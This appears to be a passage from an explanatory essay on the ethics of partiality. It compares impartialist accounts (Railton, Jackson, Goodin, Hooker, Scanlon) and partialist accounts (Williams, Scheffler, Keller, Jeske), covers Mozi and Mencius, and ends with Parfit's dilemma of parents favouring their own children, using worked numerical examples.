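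Suppose you have a 0.9 chance of giving a friend 6 units of benefit and a 0.5 chance of giving a stranger 10. The expected benefit is 5.4 for the friend and 5 for the stranger, so you should help the friend. If a reliable charity raises your chance of helping the stranger to 0.9, the stranger's expected benefit becomes 9, and you should give the money to the charity. This calculation gives the friend and the stranger equal weight. Jackson therefore explains why someone who weights everyone equally would often act as if they favoured their friends, but strictly speaking he does not justify partiality.

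This explanation also supports favouring some unexpected people. A social worker may understand a neglected child's needs better than the child's father does, and you may know exactly what would help a colleague who bullies you. In the medicine case, you already know that the stranger would gain the most, so Jackson's explanation gives none of the others priority over the stranger.

Knowledge is only one reason for dividing up the work. In *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy*, Goodin imagines hundreds of people on a beach watching a swimmer drown. If they all rushed in, they would get in each other's way and some might drown too. It is better to have appointed a lifeguard, which turns everyone's general duty to rescue the swimmer into one person's special duty. Goodin thinks many special duties arise in this way. Hospital patients do better with their own doctors than if every doctor divided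 his time equally among all the patients, and a child seems to develop better with a particular adult who takes her side.

Goodin mostly uses this model to explain what states owe their citizens, but it fits parents at least as well. Under it, adoptive parents have the same duties as genetic ones, since both have taken charge of a child. It also implies that you have no special duty to the unknown half-brother or the former neighbour, since nobody has put either in your care. An incompetent parent can lose the job to someone else, as a lifeguard can.

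The model also limits what parents may do for their own children. If a clerical error leaves a hospital patient without a doctor, all the doctors are responsible for that patient until one of them takes over. Similarly, Goodin says that lawyers may press their clients' cases as hard as they can only if everybody has a lawyer. By the same reasoning, parents may fight for their daughter's place at a good school if the other children also have capable adults on their side, but they should hold back when they are competing with an orphan whom nobody represents. In an earlier paper, *The Possibility of Special Duties*, Pettit and Goodin (1986) observed that the special duties of common-sense morality may benefit one person at the cost of equal or greater benefits to others. If special duties exist only to carry out general ones, there must be a limit to how far they may do this.

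### Rules and contracts

A parent who follows Goodin's model still has to notice when the division of labour has broken down. Brad Hooker's theory gives her firmer rules. Hooker thinks morality requires impartiality in justifying rules (second-order impartiality) but often not in everyday decisions (first-order impartiality). He also wants people to apply rules impartially, even rules that tell parents to favour their own children. A social worker applies rules impartially if she reports her friends for neglect as readily as anyone else.

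Hooker, a rule consequentialist, holds that an act is wrong if it breaks the code of rules that would have the best expected results if nearly everyone in each new generation accepted it. These results include the burden of teaching the code. Suppose a code of strict impartiality would do 100 units of good, but teaching it would impose a burden of 60 units because people find it so hard to stop favouring their families. A code that allows some favouritism might do 80 units of good with a teaching burden of only 10. The second code would be better, with a net benefit of 70 units rather than 40. A rule of gratitude to benefactors would probably be easy to teach as well, and it would encourage people to help one another.

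Hooker thinks the best code would require us to help people in great need, including strangers, until our sacrifices over a lifetime add up to something significant. It would also require us to prevent disasters, even when that means breaking another rule. This second requirement partly answers Railton, who rejected rule consequentialism because rules that would be excellent if everyone accepted them may have terrible results when most people don't. But Hooker's theory can still require someone to follow a rule when breaking it would do somewhat more good, and an act consequentialist like Railton will ask why anyone who cares about results should obey.

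Contract theories allow favouritism if people would agree to it under fair conditions. Someone choosing principles behind Rawls's *veil of ignorance* might turn out to be a parent, a loved child or an orphan. She would want parents to love their children, but she would also want protection in case she had no parents.

How much protection she would choose depends on how she deals with the risk. Imagine two ways of bringing up ten children, one of whom is an orphan.

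| Arrangement | Each of nine children with parents | The orphan | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents spend nearly everything on their own children | 10 | 1 | 9.1 |
| Parents also pay for good care for the orphan | 9 | 7 | 8.8 |

The economist John Harsanyi thought that someone with an equal chance of being anybody should choose the arrangement with the highest average well-being, which is the first. Rawls gave priority to the worst off, so his view favours the second. Parents may favour their own children under both arrangements, but under the second they must pay for the orphan first.

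Rawls meant his contract to settle the basic institutions of a society, so it doesn't determine who should get your dose of medicine. He saw that children of different families will have unequal chances even in a just society, and he asked whether equal opportunity would require abolishing the family. He did not think it would, because his other principles make these inequalities easier to accept. Susan Moller Okin complained that Rawls paid too little attention to injustice inside families. If households are left to run their own affairs, for example, a daughter has little protection when her parents spend everything on her brother.

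Scanlon's contract applies more directly to individual choices. In his view, an act is wrong if it would break any set of rules that nobody could reasonably reject. To test a rule, we compare different people's objections to it. A rule against ever favouring friends would intrude on everyone's life almost every day. A rule that lets us favour them in small matters places little burden on strangers, who have friends of their own. It is harder to see what serious objection anyone could have to a rule against favouring half-brothers they have never met.

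A stranger's objection to being passed over gets stronger as their need grows. Scanlon accepts that we must prevent something very bad from happening to someone if we can do so with a slight or moderate sacrifice. He compares people's objections one at a time rather than adding them together, so a thousand strangers with mild headaches would not outweigh a friend with a broken leg, but a single dying stranger might.

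### "One thought too many"

In 1976 Bernard Williams objected to any attempt to derive partiality from impartial principles. He took a case from the lawyer Charles Fried, in which a man can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. Fried had looked for a principle that would permit the man to save her. Williams thought the wife might hope that her husband would save her simply because she was his wife. If he also had to think that saving one's wife is permissible in such situations, he would have "one thought too many".

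Michael Stocker made a related objection in the same year. In his example, you are bored in hospital, recovering from a long illness, when Smith crosses the city again to cheer you up. You thank him for being such a good friend, and he replies that he was only doing his duty. You think he is being modest until you realise that he means it, and that he would have visited anyone to whom he had the same duty. The visit is still useful to you, but most people would be disappointed. Stocker thought that modern moral theories separate people's reasons from their motives, since anyone who acted directly on such a theory would miss much of what makes friendship good.

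The usual reply is that what justifies an act need not be what motivates it. A mother who comforts her baby at night doesn't think about child development, even if it explains why parents should comfort babies. Stocker's visitor mistakenly makes a moral theory his reason for coming, which no sensible theory tells him to do. Juan avoids this mistake. Heydari Fard explains that Jackson made a similar reply, in which a good person's desires already rank outcomes by how good they are, so a further desire to maximise the good would count the same good twice.

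Susan Wolf argued in 2012 that this reply underestimates Williams's point. On the usual reading, the husband's extra thought is a problem because he has it while his wife is drowning, and it would be harmless if he had it a week earlier. Wolf saw nothing wrong with wondering, as a philosophical question, what morality permits. But if the husband would save his wife only if morality permitted it, his love is already conditional a week earlier, and she might mind that just as much. On Wolf's reading, it doesn't help that Juan rarely thinks about morality when he is with Linda.

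Cocking and Oakley (1995) pressed this point against Railton. A friendship differs from other relationships partly in the conditions under which someone would end it, and these conditions matter even if that person never thinks about them. Juan would leave Linda if their marriage turned out not to be for the best. If he could do slightly more good by marrying someone else, even after allowing for Linda's misery, then as a sophisticated consequentialist he would seem to have reason to leave her, and we don't expect a husband to be disposed that way.

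Railton replies that nearly all commitments have conditions. A man devoted to both his wife and his child cannot put each of them first in every conflict, and we don't conclude that he cares about neither for their own sake. Many people would also stop loving a spouse who turned out to be a murderer. This is fair, but the murderer's wife leaves because of something he has done, whereas Linda could lose Juan without having changed, just because he could do more good elsewhere.

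*The Alienation Objection*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, describes another reply, which does not rely on hiding the theory. A utilitarian can care directly about each person, and concern for "the greater good" is then all these separate concerns taken together. John could truthfully tell Anne that he helps her for her own sake. But he would have to add that he cares about every stranger in the same way and to the same degree, which might not comfort her much.

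Baker and Maguire state the general problem in *The Alienation Objection to Consequentialism*. A theory is alienating if accepting it stops someone from taking part properly in an ideal such as friendship. If friendship has moral authority and involves doing things that consequentialism forbids, it is a counterexample to the theory unless its authority can be explained in some other way. Hooker and Scanlon can answer this objection more easily than Railton can, because their rules can require a husband to save his wife even when saving the other person would do a little more good. Williams would still object that the husband is consulting a rule.

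### When a stranger would gain far more

These theories look more generous than they are when the differences in benefit are small. They may seem to allow Juan's extra trip to see Linda if the fare would do only slightly more good for a stranger, but the trip is harder to justify if the same fare would save the stranger's life.

| View | The stranger would gain slightly more | The fare would save the stranger's life |
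|---|---|---|
| Railton | The trip is wrong, but may come from the best character | The trip is a much worse choice, and Juan has more reason to become less devoted |
| Jackson | Right if Juan is surer of helping Linda | Wrong if the charity is reliable |
| Goodin | Permissible if the stranger has a capable protector | Wrong if nobody else will help |
| Hooker | Permissible | Wrong unless Juan has already given a good deal |
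| Scanlon | Permissible | Wrong if missing the visit is at most a moderate sacrifice |

*What each view seems to imply about Juan's extra trip.*

None of these views gives Juan a general permission to visit Linda when the fare would save a life. Similarly, if the stranger in the medicine case would gain 400 units instead of 6, you would have to give your former neighbour a weight of more than 100 to justify helping him, and it is hard to see how an impartial standpoint could support that. Many partialists would agree, so this result alone does not count against impartialism.

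If Singer is right, Juan has a chance to save a stranger's life almost every time he has money to spare. Hooker deals with this difficulty by adding up sacrifices over a lifetime, so that someone who has given enough may go back to favouring his family. But suppose a man pulls a child out of a pond every morning on his way to work. After a hundred mornings he has surely made a significant sacrifice, yet most people would still expect him to save the next child. A defender of the limit can reply that almost nobody meets so many drowning children, so a rule to save them all would require very little sacrifice, whereas a rule to meet every distant need would require sacrifices without end. This explains why the two rules might differ, but the distant child still loses as much as the one in the pond.

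A strict impartialist concludes that most ordinary favouritism is wrong. Roger Crisp's "Against Partiality" (2018), which Lange cites alongside Kagan's book, is a recent defence of this view. Derek Parfit came to accept in his later work that we have reasons to give priority to people we love. At a University of Leeds philosophy seminar in 2018, Crisp raised problems for Parfit's arguments. The discussion included an argument based on Parfit's view that a person's survival over time consists only in physical and psychological connections. If so, the boundary between one life and another may be less deep than we think, which might make it harder to see why so much should depend on whose life it is.

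Crisp is less sympathetic than most philosophers to the idea that morality cannot demand so much. In a New Statesman article, *Can you really do more than what duty requires?*, he argued that people have caused much suffering throughout history by accepting low moral standards that they could easily exceed. But we cannot tell from history how high to set the standard. The standards of their time let slave owners and their neighbours think of themselves as decent people, but people have also done terrible things in the name of very demanding ideals.

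The strict view is less harsh than it sounds. Railton points out that calling an act wrong is different from saying we should blame the person who did it, and blaming Juan for visiting his unhappy wife would probably do more harm than good. David Brink suggests that the complaint about excessive demands may really be about how much authority morality should have. Juan could then accept that morality requires him to send the money and still have better reason, all things considered, to visit Linda. Brink's answer is not open to anyone who takes Sidgwick's second principle in its wider sense, as an account of everything we have reason to do.

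## What partial theories say makes a relationship count

Most partialists think that Juan has a reason to visit Linda that does not depend on how much good his love does in the world. They disagree about whether this reason comes from Linda's place in Juan's life (the projects view), from their marriage (the relationships view), or from Linda herself (the individuals view).

### Projects

Bernard Williams, who devised the example of the drowning wife whose husband has "one thought too many", gave the first answer. He thought people have *ground projects*, commitments that make them who they are and give their lives meaning. A marriage or a political cause can be one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Williams argued that someone who gave up these projects, even because morality required it, would have no reason to go on living or to do anything else, including being moral.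 He concluded that it would be unreasonable for morality to require complete impartiality.

That may be true of giving up a marriage, but Juan could easily survive missing one weekend with Linda. Stroud (2010), in *Permissible Partiality, Projects, and Plural Agency*, offers an argument that also covers ordinary cases. She asks what in a person's life should limit the demands of impartial morality. If the answer were only your own interests, you could favour yourself but not your friends. If it were a fixed list of relations, you could favour your sister over needier people even if you didn't care about her, which Stroud finds odd. If it were everything a person cares about, a fanatical supporter of the Red Sox baseball team, who only watches them play, could benefit the team instead of people in urgent need.

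Stroud therefore chooses projects, which are things people put time and effort into. Two people may be equally keen for the Democrats to win an election, but only the one who volunteers for the party has made it a project. She argues that moral demands apply only to agents, and that agents necessarily have projects. Having a project means putting energy into it rather than into other things that may be just as worthwhile, so a morality that forbade this would require agents to stop being agents.

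This shows that morality must let people have projects, but not that it must let them choose projects that do less good. Someone who devotes her life to the most effective charity she can find has a project and is still an agent. Stroud also needs to claim that people may give their projects some priority even when they could do more good by changing them.

Stroud also doubts that caring about people is mainly a matter of giving their interests extra weight. She spends hours improving her students' essays, but if she had money to give away, she would be no more likely to give it to them than to anyone else. Friends also confide in each other, enjoy each other's company and do things together. Similarly, a couple decides to move house, and a mother and daughter practise the piano every evening. Stroud suggests that acting as a "we" may be the main source of our permission to be partial. If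 she is right, a single weight cannot describe a whole relationship, though it can still describe one choice, such as who gets the medicine. A teacher might give a student a weight of 5 when correcting essays and 1 when handing out money.

The usual objection to the projects view is that it makes the loved one matter as part of my life. As Um puts it in *Solving the Puzzle of Partiality*, when you think of your projects you think about yourself, but when you think of your family and friends you think about them. Joint projects reduce this problem, because a life that Juan and Linda have built together is hers as much as his. But if Linda became too ill to take part in any of their plans, Juan would still have reason to look after her, and it would be strange if that were because he had made her care his new project.

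Projects are also too easy to give up. The drummer may stop playing, but a father can't stop looking after his children because he has lost interest in them. Stroud avoids this difficulty by arguing only for permissions. Lange reports Susan Wolf's suggestion that the duties might come from something else, such as having made someone vulnerable to us. The father may then favour his daughter because his life is built around her, and must look after her because she depends on him. These explanations are compatible, but the second would apply equally to a father who had never cared about his daughter.

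People can make almost anything a project. Bioethics Today's *Is partiality justified?* suggests that caring for one particular patient could be a clinician's ground project and give her reasons to be partial. Her devotion would be a poor excuse for treating him before sicker patients on the ward. A defender of this view can say that her job overrides her reason to favour him, but it isn't obvious that she had such a reason. Lange (2024), in *Partiality and Meaning*, proposes that legitimate partiality must be meaningful, in that it connects us with something valuable outside ourselves. This would rule out commitments built on hatred, and it means that having a project is not enough to justify partiality.

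### Relationships

Samuel Scheffler's answer starts from what it means to value a relationship. Suppose Rosa says she values her friendship with Donald for its own sake, but sees no more reason to help him than to help anyone else. It is hard to believe her. Scheffler argues that part of valuing a relationship for its own sake is seeing it as a source of reasons to do things for the other person. So if Rosa is right to value the friendship in this way, she is right to think she has these reasons.

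An impartialist could reply that people can be wrong about what is worth valuing. A duellist who valued his honour saw every insult as a reason to fight, but he probably had no such reason. Scheffler's argument therefore works only if some relationships are worth valuing for their own sake. Few people would deny that friendship is, though a strict impartialist might say it is worth valuing only because of the good it does.

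Many partialists also explain the value of relationships by the good they do, but they mean good for the people in them. Joseph Raz, for example, argued that friendship is good for us and that its duties are part of what makes it friendship, so nobody could have the good without the duties. Seth Lazar objects in *The Justification of Associative Duties* (2016) that if duties get their force from the benefits they make possible, relationships with more members should create stronger duties. Suppose a marriage adds 100 units of well-being to the life of each spouse, while shared citizenship adds 0.01 units to the life of each of 50 million people. The marriage then produces 200 units and citizenship 500,000, but nobody thinks we owe more to our fellow citizens than to our spouses.

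Lazar also describes an adult son who rejects his father. If the father's duties depended on how much the relationship benefited his son, the son could cancel them by refusing the benefit, as people may refuse other unwanted benefits. Lazar thinks the father still has duties to him. This seems right, at least if the son later needed help badly. Lazar concludes that we should regard such duties as appropriate responses to a relationship rather than as a means of producing something good.

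Niko Kolodny tries to explain why a relationship would call for such a response. His idea of resonance, which explained why fifteen years of raising a daughter matter more than one kind act, also applies to friends. Two friends might have helped each other so evenly for thirty years that neither owes the other a favour. If friendship were only a matter of debts of gratitude, they would now be free to treat each other as strangers. Kolodny can say that their whole history calls for a concern that resembles gratitude for a single act of help but has no fixed end.

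This also lets us test other relationships by asking what a single encounter of the same kind would call for. Sharing one birthday with a stranger calls for nothing, and neither does sharing fifty. Kolodny's explanation is more informative than saying that friendship is valuable, but it relies on our already having reasons in single encounters.

The main objection to the relationships view is that people don't usually act for the sake of a relationship. A friend who visited you in hospital to benefit your friendship would be almost as disappointing as Stocker's visitor, who came out of duty. Lange notes a reply, which Kolodny also gives, that a relationship can justify our concern while the other person remains the focus of that concern. A father's worry is about his daughter herself, but if someone asked why he worries about her more than the girl next door, he would say that she is his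 daughter.

Um worries instead that it makes little sense to call a relationship between parent and child valuable apart from how it contributes to their flourishing. If relationships are valuable because of their benefits, the relationships view faces Lazar's objections, but if they aren't, we need to know what else makes them valuable.

Um's own solution is to find the value in what people do together. Jayden's father chooses a toy gorilla for him at Christmas, and Alice gets an identical one from an anonymous benefactor. Only Jayden's gift expresses love, which makes it special to him. Love also joins people's interests. A wife normally wants her husband to enjoy making her happy, and would be disappointed to learn that he didn't.

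But an impartial person could accept all this. If the toy is worth 5 units to Jayden because it came from his father, and only 3 to Alice, then giving Jayden the toy does more good, and Jayden's weight can stay at 1. Um's account explains why we should give many things to our own families, but it explains rescues less well. A swimmer may be touched that a friend pulled him out of the sea, but that hardly makes his life more worth saving.

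### Individuals

Simon Keller, in his book *Partiality* (2013), argues that both views look for the reason in the wrong place. When you help a friend, your reason is the friend. He supports this with a variation on Williams's case, which Um describes in detail. You are on the lower level of a pier with a life preserver. A companion on the upper level has a better view and calls down to you:

1. You have a good reason to throw the life preserver.
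2. Someone is drowning.
3. It's someone you care about.
4. It's a good friend of yours.
5. It's Donald (you have only one good friend with that name).
6. Donald is inhaling water through his nose, not his mouth.

Keller thinks you fully grasp your reason at the fifth step, when you learn that the swimmer is a good friend, and that the sixth step adds nothing relevant. If the fifth step still leaves something out, the reason must concern Donald himself.

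Um objects that the case has only one person in the water. The second message already gives you enough reason to throw the life preserver, and the later ones merely make your motive more vivid. To test partiality, we need two people drowning and one life preserver. If your companion shouts that Donald and Trevor are both drowning, Donald's name helps you choose only because you know he is your friend.

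Keller answers with a distinction from Jonathan Dancy. Suppose you have promised to drive someone to the airport. The promise is what Dancy calls a *favourer*, a fact that gives you a reason to drive her. If she had forced you to promise at gunpoint, you would have no such reason. The absence of a threat is therefore an *enabler*, which allows the promise to give you a reason but is not itself a reason to drive her. In Keller's view, Donald's value as a person is the favourer and your friendship is the enabler. You save him for his own sake, and the friendship explains why his value gives you a reason that other people lack.

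Um replies that we don't normally mention enablers when we explain what we do. Nobody explains a trip to the airport by saying that there was no gun. But people constantly explain what they do for someone by saying that he is a friend, which suggests that friendship is part of the reason. This argument is not decisive, because an enabler can be the right answer to some questions. If someone asks why you dived in after a swimmer while the woman beside you stayed on the pier, you might say that you can swim and she can't. Your reason for diving in was the swimmer's life, and your ability only enabled you to have that reason.

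A more serious problem is that strangers would have no claim on us if a person's value gave us a reason to help only when a relationship enabled it to. Errol Lord objects that this discards what we wanted to explain, which is why friends have priority over other people who also have claims on us. Keller can avoid this result by saying that everyone's value gives us some reason to help them, and that friendship enables a friend's value to give us more reason.

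In the medicine case, suppose each unit of benefit gives you a reason with a strength of 1. The stranger would gain 6 units and a friend would gain 4, so their claims have strengths of 6 and 4. For you to favour the friend, the friendship must either enable his value to give you a second reason with a strength of more than 2, or multiply the existing reason by more than 1.5. The first option fits Keller's idea of an enabler better. In the second, friendship is what Dancy calls an *intensifier*, which makes a reason stronger.

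In *Justifying Partiality*, Lord (2016) defends a mixed view on which facts about the person and facts about the relationship both help to explain why our reasons are stronger, and our projects help to explain why relationships have this effect. This seems more plausible than an explanation that relies on only one of the three, but it also makes the original dispute less important. If Rosa needs both Donald's value and their friendship to justify helping him first, calling one the reason and the other a condition won't usually change what she should do.

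### Reasons that nothing else explains

Diane Jeske holds that intimacy simply gives us reasons to care for people, according to *Rationality and Moral Theory*, a review of her 2008 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. She thinks we know this by direct intuition and can't derive it from the value of friendship or anything else, so philosophers should stop looking for a deeper basis.

This won't persuade anyone who lacks the intuition. Godwin would ask again what magic there is in the word "my", and Jeske could only appeal to the intuition he lacks. But impartialists also have to accept some claims without further argument. Sidgwick thought his first principle, that everyone's good matters equally, was self-evident. If he could rely on intuition, it is hard to object to Jeske's method, although one may still disagree with her conclusions.

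In *The Scope and Limits of Partiality*, Jeske (2024) defends her position against Keller and Lord, arguing that neither the projects view nor the individuals view offers a compelling case against the relationships view. Her version has an advantage over versions that give relationships a value of their own. It treats the fact that Donald is Rosa's friend as a reason for her to help him, without implying that she should do so in order to serve their friendship. Thinking "Donald needs help" and thinking "my friend needs help" can then be two ways of recognising the same reason, so Keller's case on the pier doesn't require a choice between them.

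Jeske does not think this justifies the way most of us live. We have equally fundamental reasons to care for people in need, whether or not we know them, so having a reason to favour a friend does not settle whether we should. She also thinks people can have intimate relationships with their dogs and cats. On her view, a man could have a special reason to look after his dog but none to look after a half-brother he has never met.

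Jeske's approach is little help in disputed cases. Kolodny can compare a long history with a single encounter, but someone who thinks intimacy is basic has to consult her intuitions about each kind of relationship. This works fairly well for close friends, about whom most people agree, but less well for colleagues or distant cousins.

### Ties we didn't choose, and people with fewer ties

Scheffler set out two objections to any view on which relationships create duties. The *voluntarist objection*, already discussed in connection with kinship, concerns the burden on the person who has the duty. A woman who must give up far more for her ailing father than for a stranger loses a good deal of freedom because of a tie she never chose.

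Lange describes three possible replies. The first is to find an agreement behind the duty, which works well for spouses but badly for daughters. The second is to find something similar to an agreement. If the woman has spent her adult life accepting and returning her father's affection, she has helped create the relationship, much as friends do. Jeske can say something like this, since intimacy develops through what people do. But this reply gives no duties to a daughter who has always kept her distance.

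The third reply is that some duties don't depend on consent. We never agreed to help drowning swimmers, yet a person alone on the riverbank may have to make a considerable sacrifice to help one. Voluntarists answer that anyone in that position would have the same duty, whereas only a daughter is supposed to have a daughter's duties. That difference is real, but it doesn't explain why only the daughter's duties should require consent.

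Lazar gives an example that supports the third reply. A bushfire reaches a house where an infant is trapped, and the danger is so great that nobody would have to go in for a stranger's child. Lazar thinks the child's father may have to go in. Few people would accept the excuse that he had never planned to have a child. But an infant is helpless and the father has normally taken charge of the child, so the example shows less about what grown-up children owe their parents.

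The *distributive objection* is made on behalf of people outside the relationship. Suppose Amir, Bea and Carl each spend five hours a week helping each of the other two, so everyone gives and receives ten hours of help. Amir and Bea then become close friends. Each now gives the other eight hours and Carl two, while Carl still gives each of them five.

| | Amir receives | Bea receives | Carl receives |
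|---|---|---|---|
| Before the friendship | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Friends move hours from Carl to each other | 13 | 13 | 4 |
| Friends find extra hours for each other | 13 | 13 | 10 |

*Hours of help each week.*

Amir and Bea already enjoy each other's company, and they also get more help than Carl, who has no close friends. If their friendship gives Amir and Bea duties to each other, morality seems to require them to make this inequality worse.

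The usual reply is that friends owe each other more without owing anyone else less. In the last row of the table, Amir and Bea each take three extra hours out of their own free time, and Carl still gets his ten. This answers part of the objection, but extra time won't help if Bea and Carl are both drowning and Amir can save only one of them. Before he and Bea were friends, Amir might have tossed a coin, giving Carl an even chance, but now he will save Bea.

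As with Goodin's parents and lawyers, partiality is easier to defend when everyone has somebody on their side. If Carl had a close friend, he might lose his even chance with Amir but gain a better chance with the friend. The objection is therefore strongest when made on behalf of lonely people, and of poor people whose friends are also poor. It gives us a good reason to limit how much friends may favour each other and to make sure that people like Carl get help from elsewhere, but it doesn't show that Amir has no more reason to help Bea than to help Carl.

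### Who gets the medicine

Each of the three candidates for your dose of medicine would gain 4 units from it, while the stranger would gain 6. None of the three is a close friend, so they are hard cases for theories that start from love and friendship.

| Account | Unknown half-brother | Business partner | Former neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | Only if finding your family is a project of yours | Yes, if running the firm with him is central to your life | No |
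| Relationships (Kolodny) | No, because you have no history together | Perhaps, if you have worked together for years | Yes for gratitude, but one act of help is not a relationship |
| Individuals (Keller) | Only if descent can be an enabler | Only if working together can be one | Only if a past kindness can be one |
| Basic reasons of intimacy (Jeske) | No | Only if you have become close | Only if you were close |

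*Whether each account seems to give you a special reason to help.*

Kinship gets the least support from these accounts. Keller's leaves open whether it counts, because we can't tell from Donald's value as a person which relations enable that value to give someone a special reason. On the other accounts, a relative counts only if something else is true of him, such as that he shares a history with you or has a place in your plans.

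Shared interests count when they involve doing things together, but merely depending on someone does not seem to be enough. Suppose you and a partner run a firm, and an insurance payment would save it if he died. If you care only about the firm, your project no longer gives you a reason to save him. If you care about running it with him, the project still gives you a reason, and the years you have spent working together may give you another. On Kolodny's account, those years count for less if all he ever wanted from you was money.

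Good will matters most to Kolodny, because freely given help is the clearest case of an encounter that calls for something in return. But the neighbour helped you only once, so unless you had a longer history, his claim rests on gratitude, which a partialist has to defend separately from friendship. We can't tell from any of these accounts whether one brave act is enough to give him a weight above 1.5.

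## Two arguments against special concern: self-defeat and evolutionary origin

Partialists usually start from convictions that nearly everyone shares, for example that Amir may save Bea before Carl because she is his friend. Two arguments challenge these convictions without looking closely at friendship or family life. The first is that when everyone favours their own people, those people can end up worse off. The second is that evolution would have given us these convictions whether or not they were true, so the fact that we hold them is poor evidence that they are true.

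### Mozi's caretaker

An early argument related to the first comes from Mozi, a Chinese thinker active from the late fifth to the early fourth century BC. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mozi* describes him as the first major intellectual rival to Confucius and his followers. Defoort (2005) notes in *The Growing Scope of Jian 兼* that translators have called his best-known doctrine, *jian'ai*, "universal love", "impartial caring" and "inclusive care", among other things. In the chapter the Chinese Text Project titles *Universal Love III* in English, Mozi blames the disasters of his time, such as large states attacking small ones and the strong oppressing the weak, on people who put themselves and their own side first.

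Mozi then imagines a man who must leave his parents, wife and children in someone's care while he goes to war or to a distant country, perhaps never to return. One candidate thinks he could never care about a friend's parents as he does about his own, and he lets his friends go hungry. The other looks after his friends' families as if they were his own. Mozi thinks everyone would choose the second man, because on this matter "there are no fools in all the world", in the translation quoted by Warp, Weft, and Way's *Episode 27 of This Is the Way*. People who criticise impartial caring would therefore contradict themselves by choosing a man who practises it.

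But the traveller chooses an impartial caretaker because he cares about his own family. He can consistently want others to be impartial while remaining partial himself. Mozi also makes the choice too easy, because his partial man is too selfish to feed a friend. Suppose a caretaker has 60 bowls of rice for his own household of three, the traveller's family of three and 24 hungry neighbours. A strictly impartial caretaker would give everybody two bowls, so the traveller's family would get six. An old friend who divided the rice equally between the two households would give the family 30. Most travellers would prefer the friend, who is partial to them.

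In the same chapter, Mozi argues that a good son wants other people to treat his parents well, and that the best way to achieve this is to treat theirs well first. He also counts disobedient sons and unkind fathers among the world's disasters. It therefore seems unlikely that he wanted to abolish family duties, though his critics alleged that he did.

### Mencius and Yi Zhi

The most famous of these critics was Mencius, a Confucian of the fourth century BC, who complained that Mozi's doctrine amounted to having no father. Confucians believed in graded love, which begins with one's relatives. In the book named after him, Mencius defends this view against a Mohist called Yi Zhi. Mohists recommended simple funerals, but Yi Zhi had buried his parents lavishly, and Mencius took this to show that Yi Zhi did not live by his doctrine. Yi Zhi answered that love has no grades, although we begin practising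 it with our parents.

Mencius asked whether Yi Zhi really believed that a man loves his neighbour's baby as much as his brother's. He said that Heaven gives each thing one root, and that Yi Zhi had given himself two. On a common reading, he meant that concern for other people has to grow out of family affection, while Yi Zhi relied on both family affection and a separate doctrine of equal love. Mencius then described people long ago who threw their dead parents into a ditch. When they later passed by and saw foxes and flies eating the bodies, sweat broke out on their foreheads. They went home for baskets and spades and covered the bodies. Nobody had taught them to care, and they weren't trying to impress anyone.

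Yi Zhi's position resembles Goodin's, since both begin with equal concern and then assign each person somebody to look after. Mencius is probably right that few people come to love their parents by first caring about everyone equally. But where concern begins does not determine how strong it should be later. Mencius thought that anyone would be alarmed to see a stranger's child about to fall into a well, and he advised people to extend the care they show their own elders to other people's. He does not explain why extending it until it was equal would be going too far.

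It is also unclear whether the Confucian duty to parents comes from descent. A pupil complained to Confucius that three years was too long to mourn a parent. After the pupil left, Confucius remarked that a child spends its first three years in its parents' arms. This care gives the child a reason to be grateful for its parents' good will, and an adopted child has the same reason.

### Parfit's parents

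Mozi's traveller wants everyone else to be impartial. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) asked what happens when everyone, including oneself, successfully follows ordinary morality. He imagined two parents who cannot communicate, each of whom can either benefit their own child or give the other's child a somewhat greater benefit. Parfit only ranks the outcomes, but to make the case easier to follow, suppose each parent can give their own child 4 units of benefit or the other's child 6.

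| | You favour your child | You favour my child |
|---|---|---|
| I favour my child | Mine gets 4, yours gets 4 | Mine gets 10, yours gets 0 |
| I favour your child | Mine gets 0, yours gets 10 | Mine gets 6, yours gets 6 |

You and I can each make our own child 4 units better off by favouring that child, whatever the other parent does. If we both do this, each child gets 4, but each would have got 6 if neither of us did. The two farmers at harvest time had the same problem, but these parents aren't selfish. Parfit points out that two prisoners' lawyers would do just as badly if each put his own client first. The problem comes from giving priority to anyone, whether oneself or somebody else.

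As with the dose of medicine, a parent favours her own child here only if she gives the child a weight above 1.5. Two parents who each used a weight of 1.2 would help each other's children and avoid the problem. But if each had to choose between 4 units for her own child and 4.5 for the other's, both would favour their own, since 4 × 1.2 is 4.8, and both children would get less. Any weight above 1 causes this problem in some case of this kind. If both parents use a weight of exactly 1, they both want the largest total benefit, so they cannot defeat each other's aims in this way.

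Parfit admits cases with two parents are rare, but he thinks cases with many are common. Suppose 100 families fish in the same lake. When a mother limits her catch, her own children lose 5 units, but the fish recover a little and the children of every family, including hers, gain 0.25. Her restraint leaves her children 4.75 units worse off, whatever the other families do. But if all 100 families hold back, each family's children lose 5 units and gain 25, so they are 20 units better off than if nobody had.

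Parfit concludes that we must revise ordinary morality so that, in such cases, we should all ideally stop giving priority to our own children. Since some people won't, he thinks each of us ought to do so if we expect enough others to join in. "Enough" means that those who take part together do better for their own children than if nobody took part. On the lake this takes 21 families, because 21 × 0.25 is 5.25, just over 5. If there are only two parents, both have to take part. Under Parfit's revision, you therefore don't have to help my child if you expect me to ignore yours.

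Parfit thinks that morality is a code for all of us. We want our children to do well, so a code fails by its own standards if it makes each of us worse at achieving this when everyone follows it. He accepts that egoism can be correct even if things go badly when everyone follows it, because it is a theory of what is rational for one person and is not meant to work for a group. He also points out that if the parents could talk, then by ordinary morality itself they should exchange promises to help each other's children, because making that promise would be the best thing each could do for their own child.

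A parent might object that she wants to look after her son herself, not just to know that he is well looked after. Parfit replies that this would be a bad reason to stop someone else from rescuing him. Even when it matters that the parent provides the benefit, the dilemma can still arise. For example, I may have to choose between spending an hour with my son and covering your shift so that you can spend two hours with yours, while you face the same choice. If we each take the single hour, both boys get less time with their parents than if we had covered for each other.

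Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, strongly disagrees with Parfit's claim that common-sense morality "fails in its own terms". Ordinary morality may not be mainly about achieving aims. If a father's duty is to keep rules, such as feeding his children before he feeds others, he has succeeded once he has kept them, however things turn out. This seems true of some duties, and Parfit allows that it may not matter whether we manage to keep trivial promises. But most parents would be dismayed to learn that their children were hungry because every parent had kept the rules.

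Parfit also makes an exception for love. Suppose you and I each have four children in mortal danger, and each of us can save either one of our own or three of the other's. If we both save our own, two children survive instead of six. Parfit thinks that loving parents may be unable to do otherwise, and that it is better on the whole for parents to love their children, even if fewer children survive in such cases. He does not extend this exception to governments, which he thinks ought to be able to stop putting their own citizens first when this would be better for the citizens of every country.

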